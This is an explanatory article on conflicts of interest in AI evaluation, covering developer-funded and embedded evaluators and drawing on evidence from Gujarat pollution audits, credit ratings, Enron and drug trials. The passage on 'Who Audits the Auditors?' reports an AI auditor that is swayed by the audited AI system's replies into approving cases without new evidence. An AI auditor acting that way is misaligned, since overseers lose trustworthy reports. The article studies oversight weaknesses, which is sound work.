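# Conflicts of interest in AI measurement: consultants, industry-funded evaluators and what they leave unmeasured

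## The argument that private measurement will serve commercial interests

AI evaluation means testing artificial intelligence systems, and examining the companies that build them, to learn what the systems can do and what harm they may cause. Governments, customers and the public depend on the results because few of them can inspect a model themselves. Private consultancies, research nonprofits, start-ups and industry associations do much of the work. Many take money from the companies whose systems they examine, or need those companies' permission to examine anything.

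Whittlestone and Clark (2021) predicted in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* that unless governments learned to measure AI themselves, the private sector would fund measurement that served "narrow commercial interests rather than broad, civic interests". The prediction became more relevant in September 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI, which develop some of the most capable ("frontier") models, promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Huo (2026) covered this expansion of outside evaluation for the American broadcaster NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, and found doubts about the science of evaluation and the field's independence.

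### Basic terms

*Measurement* is the gathering of information that reduces uncertainty about something, here an AI system or its effects. In the 2018 Gender Shades project, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru measured how well commercial face-analysis systems performed for people of different genders and skin types. *Monitoring* is measurement repeated over time to detect changes, such as by running the Gender Shades test again after every update. Developers keep changing their systems after release, so a good result for one version may not hold for the next.

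An *audit* compares a system or a company with stated criteria and reaches a conclusion for others to rely on. For example, an Illinois law will require large frontier developers to undergo yearly audits on catastrophic risk from 2028. "Evaluator" is a broader term for anyone who tests or assesses a system or its developer, with or without fixed criteria.

A *third party* is an evaluator that is neither the developer nor its customer, such as a research institute that tests a company's chatbot. A third party is not necessarily independent. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) say that independent evaluators must be able to use their own judgement and report their findings without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and model access. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep operating over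 time.

A *conflict of interest* is a tie that gives an evaluator a reason to favour a particular finding, whether or not the evaluator acts on it. Anthropic (2025) announced a commercial partnership to train about 30,000 staff of the consultancy Accenture on its Claude models. Nine months later, Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, an outside assessor who works inside the developer with access to internal systems and staff. Accenture has built a line of business around Claude, so it has a reason to avoid a harsh finding that would hurt the product.

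*Capture* is a lasting state in which a body meant to serve the public serves the firms it examines. A state agency that licensed AI evaluators would be captured if, year after year, it approved only the tests that the largest developers proposed. A *negative externality* is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction and is not included in the price. If a fraudster uses a voice-cloning subscription to rob a pensioner, the pensioner, who never dealt with the seller, bears a loss that the subscription fee does not include.

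### Who does the measuring

Consultancies and accounting firms sell AI assessment alongside their other services, often to the same clients. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes work that includes attacking models to expose faults, assessing their alignment (roughly, whether a model pursues the aims its makers intended) and testing their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this capacity over five years.

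Some evaluators are nonprofits funded mainly by grants from donors. The best known is METR, which evaluates frontier models. Anthropic began giving it employee-like access in October 2026. Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of these groups still have close links to the AI industry and to charities tied to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has funded much work on AI risk. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some evaluators have been attacked for such links.

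Start-ups sell tests or software, and a developer whose models they test can later become a customer. Apollo Research, which examines models for hidden misbehaviour, published *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) on a website that also advertises its product, Watcher.

Consortia run by developers least resemble the usual outside examiner, because they mostly set out how examinations should be done. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of frontier developers, described how its member firms use third-party assessments "where appropriate".

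### Choosing, paying, admitting and publishing

How far an evaluator can act on its own judgement depends on who chooses it, who pays it, who gives it access to the system and who decides whether its findings are published. One company may control all four. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes something close to this as normal, with frontier companies largely deciding what is assessed, who tests it, who pays and what is made public.

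But different parties can hold these powers. Donors may pay a nonprofit that a developer has chosen and given access, while the nonprofit keeps the right to publish. The METR arrangement partly fits this pattern. Anthropic selected METR and gave it access, and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that developers may still seek advance notice and review before publication to protect sensitive information, and that overly strict terms could delay disclosure or discourage evaluators from raising concerns. It treats these terms as a matter for negotiation before the work starts.

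The most familiar incentive problem arises when a developer chooses and pays its own auditor. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) sort auditors into a developer's own staff, firms the developer selects, firms a public authority appoints, and public bodies themselves. A firm has a reason to be lenient if it hopes the developer will hire it again, but a reason to do good work if the public authority makes that decision. Stein and colleagues stress that these types are idealised. In practice, many publicly appointed auditors also have conflicts of interest, for instance because they do consulting work at the same time.

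Access matters more in AI than in many older audit industries because the developer holds the model, the training records and the usage logs. Even an evaluator with its own money and full freedom to publish can learn little if the developer restricts its access. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of assessors but finds that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

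The same separation appears where no company is in charge. In a 2025 testing exercise among government AI institutes, Kenyan researchers wrote new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, while Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing and analysis. Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running the models. They also reviewed twelve African evaluation projects and found that those with authority over a test's design but no control of the infrastructure it ran on were never more than partly independent.

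### The 2021 proposal

Whittlestone (then a researcher at the University of Cambridge) and Clark wrote mainly about what governments should do. They argued that facial recognition, deepfakes and biased software kept surprising officials because officials lacked detailed, timely information about AI. They wanted governments to build a permanent capacity to measure and monitor both the AI systems already in use and the progress of research towards new ones, starting with small pilots tied to a clear policy need. Their examples included a national record of concrete harms and a survey of which people AI datasets represent and which they leave out.

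Under the proposal, governments could subcontract parts of the work to companies or universities, provided they set the objectives and kept the core infrastructure, such as combined datasets and search tools, in public hands. Whittlestone and Clark thus objected less to private involvement in measurement than to private control over its purpose.

They made a similar point about standards. The European Union had just proposed a law requiring high-risk AI systems to undergo a conformity assessment, a check that a product meets legal requirements. They warned that without active government involvement, industry could capture the standards for these checks and, in their best-known phrase, "mark their own work". They wanted governments to help decide what the checks should contain, though they did not expect governments to perform most of them.

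Whittlestone and Clark expected "some version" of three developments if governments declined the proposal. First, private interests would exploit the lack of measurement to deploy AI with negative externalities, and governments would lack the tools to respond. Second, the knowledge gap between industry and government would widen, so harmful deployments would surprise lawmakers and lead to hurried, ill-informed laws. Third, other interests would fill the information gap, most likely through private funding of measurement schemes that suited commercial needs. These predictions are hard to refute because they include no dates or thresholds.

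Clark worked at Anthropic, an AI developer, when he co-wrote the paper, so he had a possible conflict of interest too. The proposal would put developers under more public scrutiny, which goes against his employer's obvious interest. But governments would test only what an ordinary customer can buy and would seek no privileged access to company internals, a limit that a developer might welcome. Governments would therefore not need developers to grant them access, but they could not test anything a company has not released.

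Five years later, Anthropic is funding Accenture's evaluation work directly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company says the money should come from pooled or government sources, neither of which exists yet. In this case, private funding of measurement has arrived much as the 2021 paper predicted. But the paper gives little argument that privately funded measurement will follow narrow commercial interests.

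### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the reasoning runs as follows.

1. Governments lack measurement of their own, so others supply it.
2. Developers choose, fund or admit those who supply it.
3. This dependence tilts findings in the developers' favour.
4. It also tilts what evaluators measure, so harms to outsiders go uncounted.
5. Those who rely on the results cannot see the gap.

The conclusion is that governments and the public will have a picture of AI that suits the companies that make it. Evaluators could be too lenient in what they report or too narrow in what they study, and either problem could occur without the other. Even if every published figure were accurate, the picture would still be misleading if nobody had studied the harms to people who aren't customers.

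The claim that governments lack measurement would be weaker if public bodies regularly tested widely used systems with their own staff and on questions they chose themselves. Some such bodies now exist. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) brings together nine countries and the European Union, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes an American government programme that tests models on data hidden from their developers. The claim is stronger for systems already in use. In 2024, civil society groups with limited capacity drove the monitoring of these systems, according to *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024). A March 2026 report by NIST, the American standards institute, still found this monitoring underdeveloped, according to *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap*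 in Issues in Science and Technology.

The claim that developers choose, fund or admit their examiners would be wrong if decision-makers relied mostly on evaluators who needed nothing from a developer. Gender Shades shows that such independent evaluation is possible. It tested products on the open market, and IBM responded by updating its system. The claim is therefore too strong for tests that any customer could run, but it fits tests of unreleased models, internal safeguards and company conduct much better.

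On tilted findings, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that an auditor may believe future work or continued access depends on a favourable result. It also identifies the main opposing pressure, which is that auditors depend on their reputation for integrity. Much depends on which pressure is stronger. It would seriously weaken the premise if evaluators who depended on developers reached the same verdicts on the same systems as evaluators who did not, or if evaluators often published damaging findings and kept their contracts. Older audit industries offer more direct evidence, because researchers there have compared auditors under different payers.

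Developers do pay to measure some harms to outsiders, such as those an AI-enabled biological attack would cause, so the premise about what goes unmeasured can reasonably claim only that common, smaller harms to non-customers get less attention than they would if someone else set the agenda. Kalkar and colleagues object that proposals for licensed evaluators concentrate on catastrophic risk. They cite a draft bill from Anthropic under which government would act only on an imminent risk of, for example, 50 or more deaths or $1 billion in damage. Kalkar and colleagues are evaluators themselves and could gain work from a wider remit, which is a reason to check their claim against other evidence.

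Slow and scattered harms are hard to measure no matter who pays, and this difficulty could instead explain why evaluators neglect them. If evaluators with no ties to developers neglected the same harms to the same degree, dependence on developers would explain little of the neglect.

Finally, if evaluators routinely stated who had paid them, what access they had received and what they had left untested, readers could see the gap and officials could discount the results accordingly. Lawsuits, journalists and incident databases could also reveal harms that no evaluator had looked for. But studies that were never run are hard to notice, and outsiders often lack the data to run them. Anthropic acknowledges that a handful of labs hold the data on real-world use, and that the analyses labs publish often answer "the lab's questions".

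### Why the argument needs no bad faith

A developer can bias results in its favour just by choosing which evaluators to keep. Suppose five evaluators honestly estimate how often a model gives dangerous medical advice. Because their methods differ, they report 6, 8, 10, 12 and 14 per cent, which average to the true rate of 10 per cent. The developer then renews the three contracts whose methods it finds most reasonable, and these happen to be the three with the lowest figures. If nothing else changes, next year's average will be 8 per cent, although no evaluator has altered a number. The developer may sincerely believe that the stricter methods were unsound.

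An agenda can narrow in the same way. A developer deciding whether to release a model pays for answers to the questions that affect that decision. Evaluators hire people and build tools to answer those questions, and they get better at it, while nobody pays them to answer other questions.

Pressure can also affect individuals without their noticing. Kalkar and colleagues cite research on expert bias, which finds that interests and commitments influence what experts notice, which evidence they pursue and how they present it. Forensic science has had to build safeguards against this bias because good intentions do not protect examiners from it. Adan and colleagues cite Meredith Whittaker, a critic of the technology industry, who argued that researchers who depend on industry infrastructure feel pressure to avoid findings that might make them lose access, even when nobody censors them.

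Showing that a particular evaluator is honest therefore does little to answer the argument. Comparing evaluators chosen by developers with those chosen by others would do much more.

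## How being chosen and paid by the audited firm changes findings

Most of the evidence on whether dependence on a client tilts an examiner's findings comes from older fields, chiefly pollution control, finance and medicine.

### What an honest report costs the auditor

Suppose an audit firm earns $10 million a year, and one of its clients deserves an adverse report. If the auditor writes one, the chance that the client leaves rises by 50 percentage points, and a departing client takes five years of fees with it. If the auditor passes the client anyway and somebody finds out, the firm loses 40 per cent of its other business for the same five years. An auditor who cares only about money will be lenient when

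q × s > p × k × (1 − s)

Here s is the client's share of the firm's revenue, q is the added chance of losing that client (0.5), p is the chance that someone catches the auditor, and k is the share of its other business that the firm then loses (0.4). The firm's size and the number of years cancel out.

| Client's share of revenue | Expected fees lost through an honest report | Fees lost if someone exposes leniency | Chance of exposure above which honesty pays |
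|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $1.25 million | $19 million | 7% |
| 10% | $2.5 million | $18 million | 14% |
| 20% | $5 million | $16 million | 31% |
| 40% | $10 million | $12 million | 83% |
| 50% | $12.5 million | $10 million | no chance is high enough |

If a regulator re-checks one report in five, and a re-check always exposes a false report, an auditor earns more by reporting honestly as long as no client supplies more than about 14 per cent of the auditor's revenue. If the regulator re-checks one report in fifty, that limit falls to about 1.6 per cent.

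Taking away the client's power to dismiss its auditor has a larger effect. If a public body assigns auditors at a fixed fee, the client can no longer dismiss them, and even a small chance of a re-check makes honesty the better choice. Who pays the fee then matters little. But if nobody re-checks the work, the auditor has no financial reason to be accurate, and has a reason to skip careful testing because it costs money.

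The figures are invented, but there is evidence for the basic threat. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, cite research showing that companies are more likely to change auditors after a critical report. They also note that a partner's career can depend on a single account even when the firm's survival does not. For a partner with three equal accounts, the break-even chance of exposure under the formula is 63 per cent, however small those accounts are to the firm.

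### Leniency, shopping and unconscious bias

An auditor who follows this arithmetic knows that the report is false. More re-checks and heavier penalties should deter such deliberate leniency.

A company can also get a mild report by choosing a lenient auditor, as in the earlier example of the developer that renewed three of its five evaluators. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reviews evidence on this from several industries. Car owners who can choose their inspector pick lenient ones, and they tend not to return to an emissions-testing station that has failed their car. Taking away the choice of auditor does more to prevent this than penalties for false reports, which do little if the lenient auditor sincerely believes the results.

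Moore and colleagues think unconscious bias is far more common than corruption. They call the process "moral seduction", a build-up of pressures that most professionals do not notice. They imagine an auditor who lets a borderline accounting practice pass one year. The next year the client goes slightly beyond what is allowed, and the auditor lets that pass too, because objecting would mean having to explain the earlier decision. By the fourth year the two are working together on a cover-up, although the auditor never decided to be corrupt.

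Experiments suggest that working for someone shifts a professional's judgement. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, gave 139 auditors at a large accounting firm five invented cases in which the accounting rules had no clear answer. Those who read that the company had hired them approved its accounting 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those who read that an outside investor had hired them. The auditors' own valuations differed in the same direction, but that difference was not statistically significant. The effect is modest, but nobody's income depended on the answers, and the participants had all recently come from Arthur Andersen, the auditor that closed after the Enron scandal, so they had reason to be strict.

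In a second experiment, members of the public acted as agents for the buyer or the seller of a fictional company. The researchers then asked each agent for a private, impartial estimate of the company's value and paid a bonus for estimates close to an expert panel's figure of $14 million. Sellers' agents estimated $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents estimated $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their estimates by only about $0.1 million. Agents on a fixed fee showed about as much bias as agents who stood to gain from the deal. However, with roughly nine people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of pay.

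Courtroom experts show a similar pattern. *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* describes an experiment in which researchers paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same offenders' files for risk, and misled them about which side had hired them. Experts who believed they worked for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who believed they worked for the defense. The gap reached 0.85 standard deviations, a large effect, according to the abstract in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Adversarial Bias Among Forensic Psychologists* (2013). Even after the researchers sent the experts their scores, most thought the people at risk of such bias were unlike themselves, one of the researchers told Pacific Standard in *Bias in the Court*.

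Moore and colleagues doubt that harsher penalties can do much, because people who cannot see their own bias cannot correct it to avoid a fine. They favor changing the relationship between auditor and client.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Under the original system each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, sample the plant's waste water and chimney gases, and report to the state pollution board. The rules barred an audit firm from serving a plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm could lose its certificate for filing inaccurate reports. But the board considered the audits too unreliable for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a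 proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the required samples.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different system over two years. Their sample was 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. A lottery put about half of them under new rules:

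- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the average cost of the work and a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

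The other plants kept the old system. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at some of these plants, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent measurements under both systems.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution, while repeat readings showed that 59 per cent did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, compared with fewer than a fifth of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as compliant. The new rules cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent.

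Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report compliance at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. Better auditors joining the scheme therefore cannot explain the improvement. Unconscious bias is not a good explanation either, because a firm that invents readings at one plant and reports accurately at another is responding to incentives.

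Plants under the new rules also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower. J-PAL, a research network to which the four economists belong, puts the reduction at 28 per cent in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. Almost all of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The average effect depends partly on a few extreme plants, and it falls to 0.11 standard deviations when the researchers cap the top 1 per cent of readings.

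The dirtiest plants probably cleaned up most in response to accurate audits because they had the most reason to fear a penalty. The board threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70 per cent of cases where a plant exceeded a limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where the reading was less than one and a half times the limit.

The experiment cannot show which of the four changes produced the effect, because every plant under the new rules got all of them. The sample was too small to test each one separately. Duflo and colleagues also doubt that the changes would work alone. Without re-checks, auditors could take the higher fee and still invent readings, or share the money with the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in business despite the re-checks. And an assigned auditor has a reason not to sample if the fee does not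 cover the cost of sampling.

There is some suggestive evidence about the effects of individual parts of the new rules. When auditors under those rules began receiving a bonus for accuracy, the pollution they reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. At plants under the old rules, auditors became more accurate after their work had recently been re-checked. But the researchers did not randomise the timing of the bonus, and they call the evidence on re-checks tentative.

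In 2015 Gujarat adopted a version of the scheme statewide. Software now assigns the auditors at random, and plants pay a fixed fee. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* says that the new guidelines also require someone to double-check the auditors' work. The 80 and 28 per cent figures come from the two-year experiment, so they do not show how well the statewide scheme works. Duflo and colleagues warn that, over a longer period, the people re-checking the audits might start colluding with the auditors.

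### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Investors once paid the rating agencies. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did so in 1974, so for four years the two agencies rated the same bonds for different payers. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) uses this gap to test whether the payer affects the rating. The 2012 journal version reports that S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors were paying S&P. Once issuers paid, S&P's ratings rose to match Moody's, but only for bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit, where S&P had a stronger reason to please the issuer.

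Higher ratings are not always less accurate, though. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) finds that agencies paid by issuers became relatively more accurate and timely at predicting default after the switch to issuer-pay. On this reading, S&P's ratings rose because they had become more informative. Researchers in Gujarat could check the audits by taking a second sample, but checking a bond rating means waiting to see whether the borrower defaults, which may take years.

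A US Senate subcommittee's 2011 report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, found that Moody's and S&P had given their top rating to securities built from home loans and then, from July 2007, cut the vast majority of those ratings to junk. The agencies knew in 2006 that high-risk borrowers were falling behind, but kept issuing good ratings for another six months, according to HousingWire's *Credit ratings agencies a ‘key cause’ of the financial crisis*. Because issuers paid for the ratings, the agencies relied on Wall Street firms for new business. Managers threatened to fire analysts who lost lucrative work, according to Truthout's account of the report, *Big Profits Drove Faulty Ratings at Moody’s, S&P*.

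Two studies that Duflo and colleagues cite help to separate the effect of commercial pressure from a general failure to foresee the housing crash, which could also produce bad ratings. One found that an agency's internal surveillance team judged these complex securities more accurately than the business-oriented team that rated them, and that the gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. The other found that ratings of the same companies by an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency differed more when the issuer-paid agency had more business at stake.

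Charging investors instead can create a different conflict, because an investor who already owns a bond benefits from a high rating. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises research in which participants' ratings leaned towards their investor client's position, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated investors who might scrutinise the result. *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings* (Lucas, 2023) accepts that issuers shop for high ratings but argues that ending issuer pay would not by itself make ratings accurate. The formula above likewise implies that removing pressure from clients does not by itself make an auditor accurate if the auditor expects no re-check.

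### Enron and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Arthur Andersen both audited the American energy company Enron and sold it consulting services. Enron collapsed after it lowered its previously reported profits by $650 million. Andersen had an internal group to hold its auditors to the highest standards, but Moore and colleagues recount in their 2006 paper that senior people in the firm overruled the group's recommendations on Enron. Another Andersen client, Waste Management, overstated its earnings by $1.43 billion over five years, and regulators found that Andersen had conspired to hide the true accounts.

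By 1999, consulting and other non-audit work brought in 66 per cent of the major accounting firms' revenue and 70 per cent of their profits. In 2000 the US Securities and Exchange Commission proposed to stop auditors from selling many of these services to the companies they audited. The firms lobbied hard, and members of Congress pressed the commission to back down. It settled for requiring companies to disclose what they paid their auditors for each kind of work. That disclosure did not prevent the scandals at Enron and WorldCom.

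Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created a board to inspect audit firms and punish them for breaking its standards. The Act also banned auditors from selling many other services to their audit clients and required the partner in charge of an audit to rotate every five years. Moore and colleagues found the independence rules weak. Auditors could still sell tax services, the board could grant exemptions, and the same audit firm could stay with a client indefinitely. Most importantly, companies still chose and paid their own auditors. In terms of the formula, the Act made exposure more likely and more damaging but did little to reduce the client's power to leave.

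Inspection seems to improve audits. Raji and colleagues cite a study in which auditors the new board could inspect did better work than those it could not. The auditors it could not inspect mostly audited foreign companies.

The evidence on consulting fees is much less clear. Moore and colleagues cite three studies that suggest high fees biased auditors, and six others that leave the conclusion in dispute. They concede that there is only indirect evidence on whether a client's power to hire and fire auditors lowers audit quality. Part of the disagreement may come from whether researchers measure fees already paid, which give an auditor little reason to be lenient, or fees the auditor still hopes to earn, which give a strong one. Raji and colleagues cite a 2014 study that looked directly at the prospect of future fees and found lower-quality audits where clients were willing to buy other services.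 But they also cite a study of expert reports for takeover targets in which the chance to sell other services did not reduce quality.

Auditors also have reasons to be strict. A known failure can lead to lawsuits and drive away other clients. Some economists argue that large firms can more easily refuse any one client, although tests of the effect of firm size have been inconclusive. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. They expect reputation to work better in markets with a few large audit firms but, citing recent American history, suggest that it is not enough without oversight. Andersen, for example, had an established name to lose but still approved Enron's accounts, and it ended up losing its whole business.

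### Company-sponsored drug and device studies

In medical research, unlike auditing, the sponsor often designs the study as well as paying for it. Cochrane's 2017 review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, combines 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. The results below are risk ratios, which divide the rate in company-sponsored studies by the rate in the others, so 1 means no difference.

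| Outcome | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favour the product | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's own results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 |
| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 (1.05 to 1.50) | 13 |

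If 60 in every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 76 in every 100 sponsored studies did. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions. The estimate for harms comes from four papers and is too imprecise to show a difference in either direction.

The usual signs of a badly run trial do not explain the gap. Sponsored studies were no worse at assigning patients to treatments or reporting all their outcomes, and they were better at blinding (keeping people unaware of who receives which treatment). In Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017), Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, and her colleagues say a sponsor can also influence a study by choosing a favourable question or design, analysing the data selectively, or putting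 "spin" on the conclusions. For example, a trial that follows good procedures can still compare a new drug with a weak competitor.

The comparison is not a randomised experiment like Gujarat's, and companies may put their money into products that are more likely to work. But that cannot easily explain why sponsored studies' conclusions agree less often with their own results. Research on statins, a class of cholesterol drugs, also points to spin. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found larger benefits in animal studies without company money. Yet 18 of 19 studies with industry sponsorship reached conclusions that favoured the drug, compared with 21 of 28 without it, though a gap of that size could be due to chance.

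### Which conditions carry over to AI

Only a few companies build frontier models, so a specialist evaluator may depend on one or two of them for most of its income. Such an evaluator falls in the bottom rows of the table, where an auditor who cared only about money would be lenient under almost any realistic rate of re-checks. A large consultancy has many other clients, but the team that works for the developer may not. An evaluator that takes no fees can still lose access to the developer's models, and the formula works much the same way if s stands for the share of its work that needs that access.

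AI evaluation also lacks settled standards. In Gujarat, the limit for particulates was 150 milligrams per cubic metre, so an auditor who wanted to pass a dirty plant had to report a false reading. An AI evaluator can often reach a mild conclusion without lying, by choosing one reasonable test over another. Evaluators therefore have less need to lie, and there is more room for unconscious bias and for firms to shop for a favourable evaluator, as in the accounting cases without a clear answer. Penalties for false reports are also harder to apply. Raji and colleagues recommend asking narrower questions, such as whether an advertising platform breaks a particular provision of housing law, instead of whether it is biased.

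Replacing human auditors with AI models might not remove this problem. Strange Loop Canon's *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes an experiment in which an AI auditor examined borderline cases where the evidence did not justify approval. The auditor wrongly approved none of the 25 cases in which the audited AI system could not reply. When the system could reply, the auditor switched to approval in 12 per cent of cases without receiving any new evidence, and in 4 per cent when it was instructed to stay independent. The system's replies swayed the auditor even though it had no fee at stake. The whole run had only 150 cases, so the exact rates are uncertain.

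Independent re-checks of AI evaluations are rare too, and for unreleased models they need the developer's cooperation. Few AI evaluators hold a licence that a regulator could take away, and they have less experience of lawsuits than accounting firms do. An AI evaluator who biases findings is therefore probably less likely to be caught than a financial auditor, and would probably face milder consequences. Proposals to assign or pay AI auditors centrally would instead change their incentive to please the developer.

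Unlike the Gujarat plants, AI developers have a reason to want accurate findings. A plant under the old system needed only a report to give the pollution control board, but a developer may lose customers or face a scandal if it releases a model with a fault that testing could have found. It may therefore welcome a harsh private report and still prefer a mild public one. The older evidence applies better to findings a developer would rather not publish than to tests it commissions for its own engineers.

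AI systems could also be easier to re-check than factories. The engineering colleges in Gujarat usually sampled days after the auditor, when a plant's emissions might have changed. An AI developer can keep an exact copy of the model an evaluator tested and let a second evaluator run the same tests on it. The model's answers would still vary somewhat at random, but the evaluators can measure that variation by repeating the tests. A large gap between their results would then need another explanation.

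## Harms to outsiders that paying clients have little reason to measure

A second evaluator who repeats a test can catch a false result, but not a harm that the test does not cover. In Gujarat, the state had already set limits for the pollutants that auditors sampled, whereas AI developers often decide what an outside evaluator should examine.

Suppose a developer asks an evaluator whether its hiring software treats men and women equally. If the software favours men and the evaluator reports no difference, repeat tests might expose the false finding. If the software treats the sexes equally but marks down older applicants, the same report is true, and a more honest evaluator would not help those applicants because the developer didn't ask about age.

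The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American digital-rights group, ranks assessments by the breadth of their questions. The ranking ranges from "exploratory" work, which looks for possible harms without being limited to a list of known risks, to "specific" questions (CDT, 2025).

### Which tests a developer would buy

A hypothetical developer sells recruiters an AI assistant for writing job advertisements and screening candidates, and it can pay for four measurements each year. In the table, the value to the developer is the money it would gain or save by acting on the result. The value to everyone is that amount plus the value of the harm other people would avoid.

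| Measurement | Cost | Value to the developer | Value to everyone, including the developer | Does the developer buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task accuracy | $100,000 | $500,000 | $600,000 | Yes |
| Data security | $200,000 | $400,000 | $900,000 | Yes |
| Bias against applicants | $150,000 | $60,000 | $800,000 | No |
| Effects on people who never use the product | $300,000 | $10,000 | $1,200,000 | No |

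The last row might cover scammers who use the assistant to write fake job offers. The developer loses little when these scams succeed, because the victims are not its customers.

A developer that cares only about money buys a measurement when it is worth more to the developer than it costs, so it buys the first two. The other two would cost $450,000 and prevent $2 million of harm a year, nearly all of it to other people. Skipping them leaves society $1.55 million a year worse off, even if the evaluator does the first two perfectly. Developers do measure some harms to outsiders when their own share of the value exceeds the cost. They buy the data security test for this reason, although more than half of its value goes to other people.

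Some tests are not worth buying because they would cost more than they saved. Tracing the fake job offers would be one of them if it cost $1.5 million. Business groups make a similar point about legislation. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) argued on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that a set of AI bills before New York City's council could burden businesses "without commensurate benefits for consumers".

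These figures are invented, but New York City has tried to make employers buy something like the test in the third row.

### What New York City's hiring law measures

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It requires an employer that uses certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor, post a summary online and tell candidates about the tool. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes it as the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems.

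The audit compares how often a tool selects people of each sex, each race and each combination of the two. If 60 of 200 male applicants and 21 of 100 female applicants advance, the selection rates are 30 and 21 per cent. The auditor divides each group's rate by the highest rate to get its "impact ratio", which is 0.7 for women in this example. For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

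American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible disparate impact, a rule of thumb known as the "four-fifths rule". Disparate impact means that a practice disadvantages one group more than another, intentionally or not. Local Law 144 sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

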